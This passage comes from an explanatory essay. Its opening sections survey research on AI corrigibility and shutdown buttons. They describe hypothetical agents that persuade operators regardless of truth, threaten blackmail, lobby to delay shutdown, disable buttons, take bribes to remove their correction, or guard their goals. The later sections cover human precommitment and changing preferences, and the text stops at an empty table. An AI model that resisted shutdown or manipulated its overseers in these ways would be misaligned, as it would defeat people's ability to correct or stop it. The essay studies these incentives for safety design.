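Even in the limit, BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a mistake and ask better questions, such as what the best argument against a new proposal is. That seems too relaxed if people act on its answers, since a convincing but faulty drug design could hurt patients before anyone found the fault.

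Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Two goals and a button

A designer can also make an agent's goal depend on a condition. For example, an agent might maximise one utility function until someone presses a button, and another afterwards. In the simplest case, the second function rewards only shutting down. The agent has a reason to prevent the press if it expects a higher score without it, or to cause the press if it expects a higher score afterwards.

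Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction by the people responsible for it. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky proposed five requirements for a corrigible agent with a shutdown button, which Holtman (2020) restates in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*:

- It has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
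- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Holtman illustrates the problem with a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. It scores 2 for each petrol car built before a button is pressed and −2 for each one built afterwards, while an electric car always scores 1. Without lobbying, people will press the button after the sixth step. But the agent can build one fewer petrol car and lobby for a later press instead. In the simulations, it obeyed the button once it was pressed, but lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by more than a step, the agent could put it off for the whole run.

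One remedy is to raise the score for electric cars after the press. With a score of exactly 2, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the right score before starting the agent, because the agent could also lobby over a score chosen later.

Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the agent calculates its own compensation. When someone presses the button, the agent gets a reward equal to what it would have expected to earn without the press, minus what it expects to earn after it. Suppose 19 steps remain, and ignore discounting. Petrol cars would have earned 19 × 20 = 380, and electric cars will earn 19 × 10 = 190, so the compensation is 190. The agent's total from then on is 380, the same as if nobody had pressed the button, so it has nothing to gain by lobbying. Because the compensation is a fixed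 sum, the agent still does best to switch to electric cars. With Holtman's version of this correction, the simulated agent stopped lobbying however much influence it had.

A small incentive can undo indifference, however. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyzes small games in which one AI system in ten has a sign error in its goal. When the system shuts down, a naive form of utility indifference gives it the utility it expected on reaching the point where the human can press the button. If avoiding that point would slightly lower the system's utility, the system doesn't avoid it, and the human can expect to gain 0.9 per game. But if avoiding it would slightly raise the system's utility, perhaps because the system can use the button's hardware for something else, a faulty system avoids shutdown, and the one-in-twenty chance of losing 50 gives the human an expected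 loss.

Making the system exactly indifferent between the two routes doesn't solve this either, because its goal then gives it no reason to choose either. Carey considers letting the human break ties, but the system would then defer to the human whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

Holtman finds the same sensitivity in the car factory. The agent disables the button if doing so raises production by 1%, and leaves it alone if doing so lowers production by 1%. He therefore recommends a button that takes a lot of effort to tamper with. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. The agent would have to forge the messages or steal the signing key to disable this button.

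A bribe can also overcome indifference. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its own correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers such as meteorites, and may give in to threats that aren't very credible.

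The correction also makes the agent plan as if the press will never come. In one run, it improves the petrol line at the sixth step, even though the press comes right afterwards and the agent never uses the improvement. In another, it won't give up a single car to stop a fault that will later disable electric production. Holtman deals with the fault by penalizing the agent heavily if it lets its prospects after the press fall below a minimum.

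A variant called causal indifference has the agent plan for both possibilities while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs, as if the cousin's chance of coming were held at 0.5. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find that causal indifference does better than utility indifference, because the agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building other agents that won't obey it. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. A causally indifferent chatbot wouldn't try to stop its user from leaving, but it might not mention something that would make them want to leave.

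Carey and Everitt conclude that none of the earlier proposals fully works. Their own algorithm requires the agent to obey shutdown requests, to ensure that the human makes one whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and never to make shutdown harmful. Without the last requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent can apply these requirements exactly only if it knows what is good for the human, but people want a shutdown button partly in case the agent is wrong about that.

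### Preferences only between equally long courses of events

In Carey's games, a slight gain can turn an agent's indifference into a reason to avoid the button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, attributes this to the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, even a slight improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

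Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. In his ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint choc chip, yet always choose mint choc chip over mint. No set of utility numbers can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint choc chip, which must have different utilities.

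Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Take an agent that wants only paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 100 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 99 |

If resisting raises the chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9, an ordinary maximiser expects 90 paperclips from resisting and 19 from allowing shutdown, so it resists. An agent that ignores this change in probability allows shutdown, because whenever shutdown comes, it will have made one fewer paperclip if it resisted. The agent doesn't need good goals for this to work, which is why Thornley thinks POST may be easier to train than full agreement with human values. He presents it as a third line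 of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown.

His training method gives agents a lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents them from observing or remembering the lengths they chose before. Suppose an agent earns 1 in each of two rounds, but only 0.5 in the second if it repeats the length it chose in the first. Always choosing the long trajectory earns 1.5. Tossing a coin to choose between long and short earns 1.75 on average, the highest average possible with fixed odds. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't do that without remembering its last choice.

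Thornley reports that he and his coauthors tested the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and that it worked well. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about systems that keep notes or can infer their earlier choices from their surroundings. The method depends on hiding some information from the agent, which may be hard with such systems.

Critics of incomplete preferences point out that an agent with such preferences can trade its way to a loss. Suppose someone prefers mint choc chip to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. They might swap mint choc chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off without ever going against a preference. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its preferences to avoid them. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan at the start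 and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's later preferences then depend on what it did earlier. Thornley replies that designers need only know whether agents can behave this way, and they clearly can. Designers would still have to train agents to stick to their plans.

POST also does not solve some of the earlier problems. If resisting shutdown gained the agent a paperclip, resistance would be better for every length of run, so the agent would resist. The proposal therefore still depends on making resistance set back the agent's goal, as Holtman's button does. It also depends on what counts as shutdown. If the paperclip agent can leave a copy of itself running, it will make more paperclips however long its own run is. Carey and Everitt avoid this by counting a system as shut down only when any agents it has created have stopped too.

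### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Holtman's agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, including the part that makes it accept the press. Many writers expect any capable agent to protect its goals because an agent that stops wanting paperclips, for example, will probably make fewer of them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends.

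For example, suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday night, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so it seems she is never instrumentally irrational. This can be true even if people who keep a goal are usually more likely to achieve it, and it doesn't imply that AI systems will give up their goals.

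The main reply is that giving up a goal can be irrational at the time of the decision. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button today, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she neglects a necessary means to something she still wants. Southan and colleagues answer that this case is different because the missing means is the goal itself, so when the wall is left unfinished, finishing it is no longer her goal. Their critics respond that the irrationality consists in neglecting the means, which Marian does today, not in the later failure.

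The disagreement seems to depend partly on whether the goal is persistence-conditional. If Marian wants a blue wall tomorrow only if she still wants one then, the goal no longer applies once she loses it, so she has no need to press the button. If she wants the wall to be blue even if she stops wanting it, losing the goal will keep it from being achieved, so she should press the button.

An AI system could judge the whole future by its present goal, which would give it a reason to keep that goal. It could instead judge each moment by whatever goal it will have then. In that case it would have no such reason, and would do best to adopt a goal that is very easy to achieve.

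Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality makes an agent more inclined to preserve its basic desires, even if those desires are random. This doesn't directly contradict Southan and colleagues, because an inclination is weaker than a requirement, but it supports the expectation that many agents would protect their goals.

An agent with a limited goal can benefit from protecting that goal. If the laundry robot evaluates the future by its present goal, it has no reason to tamper with its clock, because it would lose 1,000 points by running past the deadline. If it evaluates each moment by the goal it will have then, it can avoid the penalty by deleting the deadline.

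## When should an agent restrict its own future choices?

People sometimes guard against their own later preferences, like an AI system that protects its present goal. Leo may throw out his cigarettes in the morning because he expects to want one in the evening. His preferences are time-inconsistent, which means that he will later reject the plan he now prefers, even though he will have learned nothing new. Economists usually attribute time inconsistency to discounting, which means giving less weight to things that are further off.

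### How discounting can reverse a preference

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.8, a reward of 10 counts as 8 if it is one day away and 6.4 if it is two days away. A person with present bias gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by an extra factor, which economists usually write as *β*. If *δ* is the ordinary daily factor and *u*ₜ is the value of what happens *t* days from now, the total is

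*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

When *β* is 1, this is exponential discounting. Suppose instead that *β* is 0.5 and *δ* is 1, so there is no other discounting. The person can have 10 on day one or 15 on day two.

| | 10 on day one | 15 on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Valued on day zero | 5 | 7.5 |
| Valued on day one | 10 | 7.5 |

On day zero both rewards lie in the future, so the person halves both and prefers the 15. On day one the smaller reward is available immediately and counts in full, so the person takes it. Someone who foresees this on day zero values the outcome at 7.5 if the early option is removed and 5 if it remains, so they would give up as much as 2.5 in value to remove it.

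Impatience alone doesn't have this effect. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.5 per day values the two rewards at 5 and 3.75 on day zero, and at 10 and 7.5 on day one. This person prefers the early reward on both days and has no reason to remove that option.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that when discounting depends only on delay, only a constant discount rate guarantees that people will keep to their plans. He imagines someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant rate, the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 and 1957, so the person confirms the plan when 1957 arrives. If the rate isn't constant, the relative weights can shift as the dates approach. A fixed preference tied to a particular date, such as wanting champagne on one's birthday, doesn't cause this problem.

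A present-biased person's preferences change over time even though they apply the same formula every day. Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, helps to explain this. Suppose someone always values $100 in a week at 10 and $100 in six days at 11. On 1 November, they value $100 on 8 November at 10, and the next day they value it at 11. They still value $100 in a week at 10, but they value the 8 November payment more because it is closer. Similarly, the preferences of the person choosing between 10 and 15 change because they rank the same two courses of events differently on the two days.

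### What to do about a later self

Suppose the person also has a third offer, which is to take 6 immediately on day zero and give up the other two. Strotz describes what happens to people who don't foresee the reversal and two strategies for people who do.

People who don't foresee that their preferences will change follow each impulse. They turn down the 6 because they expect to get 15, then take the 10 on day one. Strotz calls them spendthrifts. People who do foresee the change can use consistent planning, which means considering only plans they will carry out. They take the 6 because waiting would get them only the 10 on day one, which is worth 5 on day zero. Or they can precommit, for example by paying 1 on day zero to have the early reward withdrawn.

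The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another possibility, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person plans to wait for 15 and does so because they made that plan, even though the other option is still available.

| Approach | Outcome | Value on day zero |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each impulse | 10 on day one | 5 |
| Plan around the later self | 6 on day zero | 6 |
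| Pay 1 to remove the early option | 15 on day two, minus 1 on day zero | 6.5 |
| Choose resolutely | 15 on day two | 7.5 |

Self-knowledge can leave a person worse off if they have no way to act on it. Planning around the later self is sensible by the standards of day zero, but it produces the smallest reward. Someone who gave all three days equal weight would rather have been naive and received 10.

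Resolute choice seems the best approach, since it costs nothing. The usual objection is that on day one the person prefers the 10 to the 15, so sticking to the plan means choosing what now looks worse. McClennen replies that people who can coordinate their choices over time do better than people who can't, so a theory of rationality shouldn't forbid it. Sticking to a plan also protects against trades that leave the person worse off, as it does for Thornley's agents. Suppose a trader charges the person 1 on day zero to exchange the early reward for the late one, then 1 on day one to exchange it back. The person pays 2 and ends up with the reward they started with. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that the trader's scheme only works if the person actually switches when the time comes.

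In practice, Leo may sincerely resolve not to smoke and then smoke. If he keeps the resolution with probability *r*, relying on it is worth 7.5*r* + 5(1 − *r*) on day zero. This is better than a sure restriction, which is worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, only if *r* is above 0.6.

Strotz thought that most people learn as children to plan consistently, but that they still precommit when they can. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also mentioned Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people joined despite their low returns.

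In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He could have avoided the danger by sailing another way, but then he would have missed the song. The ropes remove only the option of steering towards the Sirens, and only until the ship has passed them. Some psychiatric patients make comparable arrangements for future episodes of illness.

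### When more options help and when they hurt

Strotz thought the main reason people don't precommit more often is uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. He thought this uncertainty also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

The economist David Kreps developed a theory of this preference for flexibility in 1979. He considered how people rank menus they will choose from later. Someone who doesn't know whether they will want fish or chicken next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only one of them. In Kreps's theory an extra option never makes a menu worse, because the person can ignore it. The person ranks menus as if they had several possible future tastes in mind and expected to choose the best dish for whichever taste they turned out to have.

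In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a theory in which an extra option can make a menu worse. Each option *x* has a value *u*(*x*), which reflects the person's considered judgment, and a temptation value *v*(*x*). The value of a menu *A* is

*W*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* both range over the options in *A*. Suppose salad has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 0, while cake has a *u* of 3 and a *v* of 2. A menu with only salad scores 6 and a menu with only cake scores 3. If the restaurant serves both, the person still chooses salad, because 6 + 0 is more than 3 + 2. But resisting the cake costs 2, so the menu scores 4. This person would pay up to 2 to eat somewhere without cake, although they wouldn't have eaten it.

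Unlike the person choosing between 10 and 15, the salad eater keeps to the plan. The restriction spares them the effort of resisting the cake. An onlooker who saw them order salad every time might wrongly conclude that they didn't mind having it on the menu.

A person can have a reason to restrict their options and a reason to keep them open at the same time. Return to the choice between 10 and 15, without the offer of 6, and suppose there is a probability *q* of an emergency on day one that would make the early reward worth 30. If the person removes the early option, they get the late reward, worth 7.5 on day zero. If they leave it available, they will take it whether or not there is an emergency, and its expected value on day zero is

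15*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 10*q*

Removing the option is therefore better only if the chance of an emergency is below 25%. A restriction that lifted only in an emergency would be worth 7.5 + 7.5*q*, which is better than either keeping or removing the option whenever an emergency is possible but not certain. It is hard to write an exception that people can use in an emergency but not when they are merely tempted.

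### What happened when people could bind themselves

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen in advance. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so this restriction was its only special attraction. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

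Of 710 randomly chosen clients who received the offer, 202 opened an account. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one, which fits the theory. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This came to 411 pesos, or about $8, per person, including those who declined. The estimate was fairly imprecise, and the average difference from a group that had only received a visit encouraging them to save wasn't statistically significant. However, people in the offer group were more likely than those in the visited group to have increased their savings at all.

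The account stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit after a year, and only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount had reached it. Clients whose restriction ended on a chosen date seem to have had few regrets, since they left their savings in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their date during the year.

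Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a more direct restriction with 2,000 smokers in the same region. Some could deposit money in an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 signed up, depositing about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

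Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test. But in a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The range reflects different assumptions about people who weren't tested. A temporary restriction may therefore help people form a lasting habit.

But the contracts probably can't account for the whole difference. In the largest wave of the experiment, 18.7% of those tested in the offered group passed after a year, compared with 13.7% in the control group. Only nine people who passed had signed a contract, and they made up about 3% of those tested in the offered group. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, about two points of the five-point gap must come from chance or from the effect of receiving the offer itself.

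Limits on phone use were much more popular. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their screen time. One group could also set daily limits on social media apps, browsers and YouTube. A limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it on the spot. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and people were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

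The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. They found no statistically significant improvement in overall well-being from the limits. But people reported using their phones less compulsively, and their willingness to pay for the limits is hard to explain if they saw them as a nuisance.

Someone can be willing to accept a restriction and still choose an unsuitable one. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment with another bank in the Philippines and 913 people on low incomes. Half of them could open an account that committed them to regular deposits towards a goal. Those who opened one chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they missed deposits. By their goal date, those offered this account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group. The corresponding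 gain from an account that only restricted withdrawals was 148 pesos.

But 55% of the people who opened the account with regular deposits defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after people opened the account, and most other clients completed their plans. John thinks bad luck can't easily explain this pattern, since unexpected expenses would probably have interrupted plans at various stages. She suggests that many people chose penalties that were too small.

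The example with 10 and 15 shows how that could happen. Suppose the person has to pay a penalty on day one if they take the early reward. The late reward is worth 7.5 to them on that day, so the penalty has to be more than 2.5 to make them wait. With a penalty of 3, they wait and never pay it. If the penalty is 2, they take the early reward and keep 8, which was worth 4 to them on day zero. They would have been better off with no penalty, because the early reward would then have been worth 5 on day zero.

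A person who slightly underestimates their present bias could choose a penalty of 2. If they think *β* is 0.6, they expect the late reward to be worth 9 on day one and conclude that any penalty above 1 will be enough. John's survey measures fit this explanation. Among people with similar present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open the account. If they did open one, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Other explanations, such as excessive optimism about income or pressure from the bank's marketers, are harder to exclude.

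Defaulting isn't always a net loss, either. Some of the smokers who failed their test reported spending less on cigarettes while trying to quit. But John's clients who stopped immediately after opening an account gained little in return for their penalty.

### Should people bind themselves more often than they want to?

People who would benefit from a restriction may not want one. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues studied about 4,500 borrowers in Mexico City. An ordinary pawn loan there has no payment schedule, and borrowers who fail to repay it within three months lose their gold and whatever they have already paid. The experiment required one group to pay in monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on late instalments, and let another group choose between this loan and the ordinary one.

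Required instalments reduced defaults by 17.5% and borrowing costs by 19%, compared with ordinary loans. Only 11% of borrowers who had a choice picked instalments, but those who would have turned them down appear to have saved at least as much as the average borrower when instalments were required. Impatience doesn't seem to explain the low take-up, because a borrower would need a discount rate of over 1,000% to prefer the ordinary loan. DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfidence is a more likely cause, though they can't establish it. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92% on average, while 44% of the lender's loans ended in default.

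This is evidence against restricting only the people who ask for it. But a lender that imposes instalments isn't helping borrowers to bind themselves, and a restriction with good average results can still be unwelcome. In an experiment on data privacy, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found demand for both commitment and flexibility. Participants could commit early to a lower-value voucher that protected their privacy, or wait and perhaps be tempted by a more valuable but more intrusive one. When committing early cost something, 10% still did it, and when keeping the choice open cost something, 14.4% still did that.

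Compulsory restrictions also make it hard to tell what is working. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a self-paced learning platform that admitted learners only with a current booking. The bookings made study more regular, whereas an earlier experiment with unenforced schedules had found no effect. But the platform also checked whether learners kept their bookings and applied the scheme to everyone, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of enforcement. The study also didn't assign learners to the scheme at random.

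### When does a restriction lock in a mistake?

A restriction is more likely to help when it blocks a passing temptation than when it blocks a choice based on learning something new. Leo expects to have a craving, give in to it and regret it the next morning. But someone who locks up money for a wedding and then breaks off the engagement has a good reason to want the money back. In both cases the later self rejects the earlier plan, so a reversal alone doesn't show that the earlier self was right.

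A person's preferences afterwards are useful evidence of whether a restriction was justified. Once the ship has passed the Sirens, Odysseus is glad that his crew ignored him. Many clients in Ashraf and colleagues' study left their money in the account when they could have withdrawn it. This evidence is less helpful when the change in preferences is lasting. Someone who commits to a career at twenty and has different ambitions at thirty may never return to the earlier preference, and a restriction still in force could keep them from acting on what they have learned.

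Strotz suggests considering when the restriction starts. He would trust Mr Smith to decide in the 1950s how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, because neither date is close enough to tempt him. Without uncertainty, he would therefore let people commit themselves in advance, provided the commitment didn't begin for a couple of years. He is more worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and postpone the sacrifice. Suppose that on day zero the present-biased person can get 8 immediately by irrevocably giving up the 15 on day two. They value the 15 at 7.5, so they accept. This binds the later self as firmly as removing the early option did, but it gives in to present bias instead of protecting against it.

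The phone limits partly follow Strotz's advice, with a delay of a day instead of two years. A person sets tomorrow's limit while the temptation is still some way off. If the limit is too strict, they can change it for the next day, so a mistake doesn't last long. A longer restriction requires a better forecast of what the person will want and more room for emergencies. It may be sensible to try a restriction for a week before accepting it for a year.

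Even a well-designed restriction favours one temporal self over another. Removing the early reward leaves the person 2.5 better off by the values of day zero and 2.5 worse off by the values of day one. Strotz compares this to a family in which the oldest brother controls an estate until he dies and the next brother takes over. The first brother could put the money in a trust that his successors can't break, but they might have divided it differently. An onlooker who weighed every day equally would prefer 15 to 10 and side with the day-zero self. The discounting formula can't justify that choice, because it only describes how each self values the rewards.

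## Which of a person's past, present and future preferences should count?

Someone tempted by an early reward has two temporal selves who disagree for about a day, but other disagreements between selves last much longer. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band. She recently lost this desire completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

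Most people would probably tell her to take the university place. But several reasons could support this advice, and they lead to different advice in other cases.

### Present preferences, later ones, or all of them

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examined the present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do what would best satisfy the desires they have now. On this theory, Blandine should study physics because she wants to, and her future desires have no weight of their own. If she knows that she will want a decent pension at seventy but doesn't care about it today, she has no reason to start saving.

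Nagel rejected this kind of view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that a reason people will have later already gives them a reason to prepare. Someone who will need to speak Italian next year has a reason to learn it now, whether or not they feel like it. Temporal neutrality, the idea that the date of a desire makes no difference to its importance, gives Blandine a reason to save for her pension. It is less convincing about past desires. Parfit, whom Pettigrew quotes, most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and his desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire. If dates make no difference, he seems to have had a reason to write poems even after he stopped wanting to.

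Parfit also argued that the usual theory of self-interest is hard to defend, because it lets people favour themselves over others but not the present over the future. Someone who asks "Why should I give weight to aims that aren't mine?" can also ask "Why should I give weight now to aims that I don't have now?" The obvious reply is that tomorrow's aims will be mine and a stranger's never will. The strength of this reply depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

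McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, objects to these views and to another, on which people should judge each period of their lives by the values they will hold in it. He suggests thinking about well-being instead of looking for a rational attitude to time. He thinks people have more well-being if they respond positively to the way their lives are going. Bykvist (2007), in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’*, agrees with most of McKerlie's points, including his criticisms of the present-aim theory.

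### Would more information settle it?

Another proposal is to count only the preferences people would keep if they had all the relevant information and thought about it calmly and clearly. This settles some cases in which preferences change. If Blandine gave up music only because she believed a false rumour that the band was about to break up, her present preference wouldn't count, because she wouldn't keep it if she knew the truth.

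Bykvist doubts that information would settle every case, because what people want when fully informed still depends on their personality, and some choices change their personality. He imagines a bachelor who favours marriage and then learns that he wouldn't favour it once he was married. If his wish to marry depended on his liking married life, he will probably lose interest. But if his religion teaches that marriage is sacred, he may still want to marry.

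One could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as preferences for whatever is really worth wanting. Bykvist points out that the preferences would then be redundant, because what is good for people would just be what is worth wanting. If married and single life were equally worthwhile, the ideal self would be indifferent, so its preferences couldn't help decide between them.

### A weighted sum of selves

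Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, recommends treating oneself as a collective of different selves instead of a single unified person. The present self then makes decisions for the whole collective, rather as a chief executive does for a company. For three selves, the value of a life is

*V*(life) = *α*₁*u*₁(life) + *α*₂*u*₂(life) + *α*₃*u*₃(life)

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the ratings that the past, present and future selves give to the life, and *α*₁, *α*₂ and *α*₃ are their weights, which add up to 1. If an option could lead to several outcomes, its value is the average of their values, weighted by probability. The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew argues that other selves can't complain about this, because they all want accurate beliefs and the present self has taken the evidence into account. They could complain if only the present self's values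 counted.

Suppose Blandine's selves rate the two lives as follows, and that her future self's values will be the same whichever life she chooses.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Physics | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The better life then depends on the weights.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Band | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 2.5 | 6 |
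| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5 | 4.7 |

Giving all the weight to the present self produces the same answer as the present-aim theory, and giving all three selves equal weight corresponds to temporal neutrality. The band becomes the better choice when the past self has more than about 30% of the weight and the present and future selves split the rest equally.

Brandt thought that past selves should have no weight, because it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. The lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed looks like a counterexample. Brandt answered that the dying man's new desire isn't ideal and that we can ignore it. Pettigrew replies that if the man's past desires don't count either, he has nothing left to base his decision on.

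Pettigrew explains the deathbed case differently. He thinks the man still has his atheist values but feels tempted to act against them because he is terrified. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems all right for Brenda to call a priest, although her past values were as firmly atheist as the man's. If Pettigrew is right, the deathbed case doesn't show that past values count, because the man's present values are enough to explain why he shouldn't send for the priest.

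Pettigrew argues from gratitude that past values should count. Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school, then gave up her own hobbies to teach Roshni, and hoped that Roshni would go to university. Roshni could reasonably let this tip the balance towards going. Similarly, Blandine's past selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without their work she wouldn't have the offer to study physics. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their wishes some weight, and that people are sometimes obliged to do so. The obligation grows with the sacrifice, and arises only if the benefit is just.

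He also gives more weight to selves who are closer to the present one in their memories, beliefs and values. This matters when a choice changes what someone values. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her now, or a police officer, which would gradually make her value conformity more. Suppose she rates conservation at 6, now and in the future, and rates police work at 3 now but would rate it at 7 once she had settled in. If each period were judged by the values she held at the time, a long police career would be better. If her present and future ratings are instead averaged with equal weights, conservation scores 6 and police work scores 5. Police work scores higher only if her present self has less than a quarter of the weight. Giving weight to her present values seems sensible, since otherwise people would have to abandon their values whenever different ones were slightly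 easier to satisfy.

Closeness is a less attractive guide in other cases. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) discusses Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Favouring closer selves supports the charity. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning supports the portraits, although her later preference seems morally better. One could give morally better preferences more weight, but the formula requires only that the weights add up to 1. Burri concludes that the formula gives limited practical guidance, though she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

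The calculation can also depend on how much detail the outcomes include, a problem Pettigrew takes from an objection by Hild. Suppose you can adopt a child who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. You expect that, before you can tell her temperament, you will come to hope for the one she doesn't have. You will rate having the child you hope for at 6 and having the other at −2, so you will rate having adopted at 2 overall. But you can already work out that you will have the child you rate at −2. Your later self therefore contributes −2 to the calculation if the outcomes include the child's temperament, and 2 if they don't. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of your selves cares about.

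### Multiplying instead of adding

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose another way of combining selves, to judge an AI system that makes a series of decisions for people who want different things. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, an evaluator counts how often each friend has been to their favourite kind of restaurant so far. The assistant's score is the product of all these counts, as though each friend at each checkpoint were a separate individual.

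To see the effect, take two friends, one who likes Thai food and one who likes Italian, and three ways of arranging twenty dinners.

| Order of dinners | Counts after ten | Counts after twenty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
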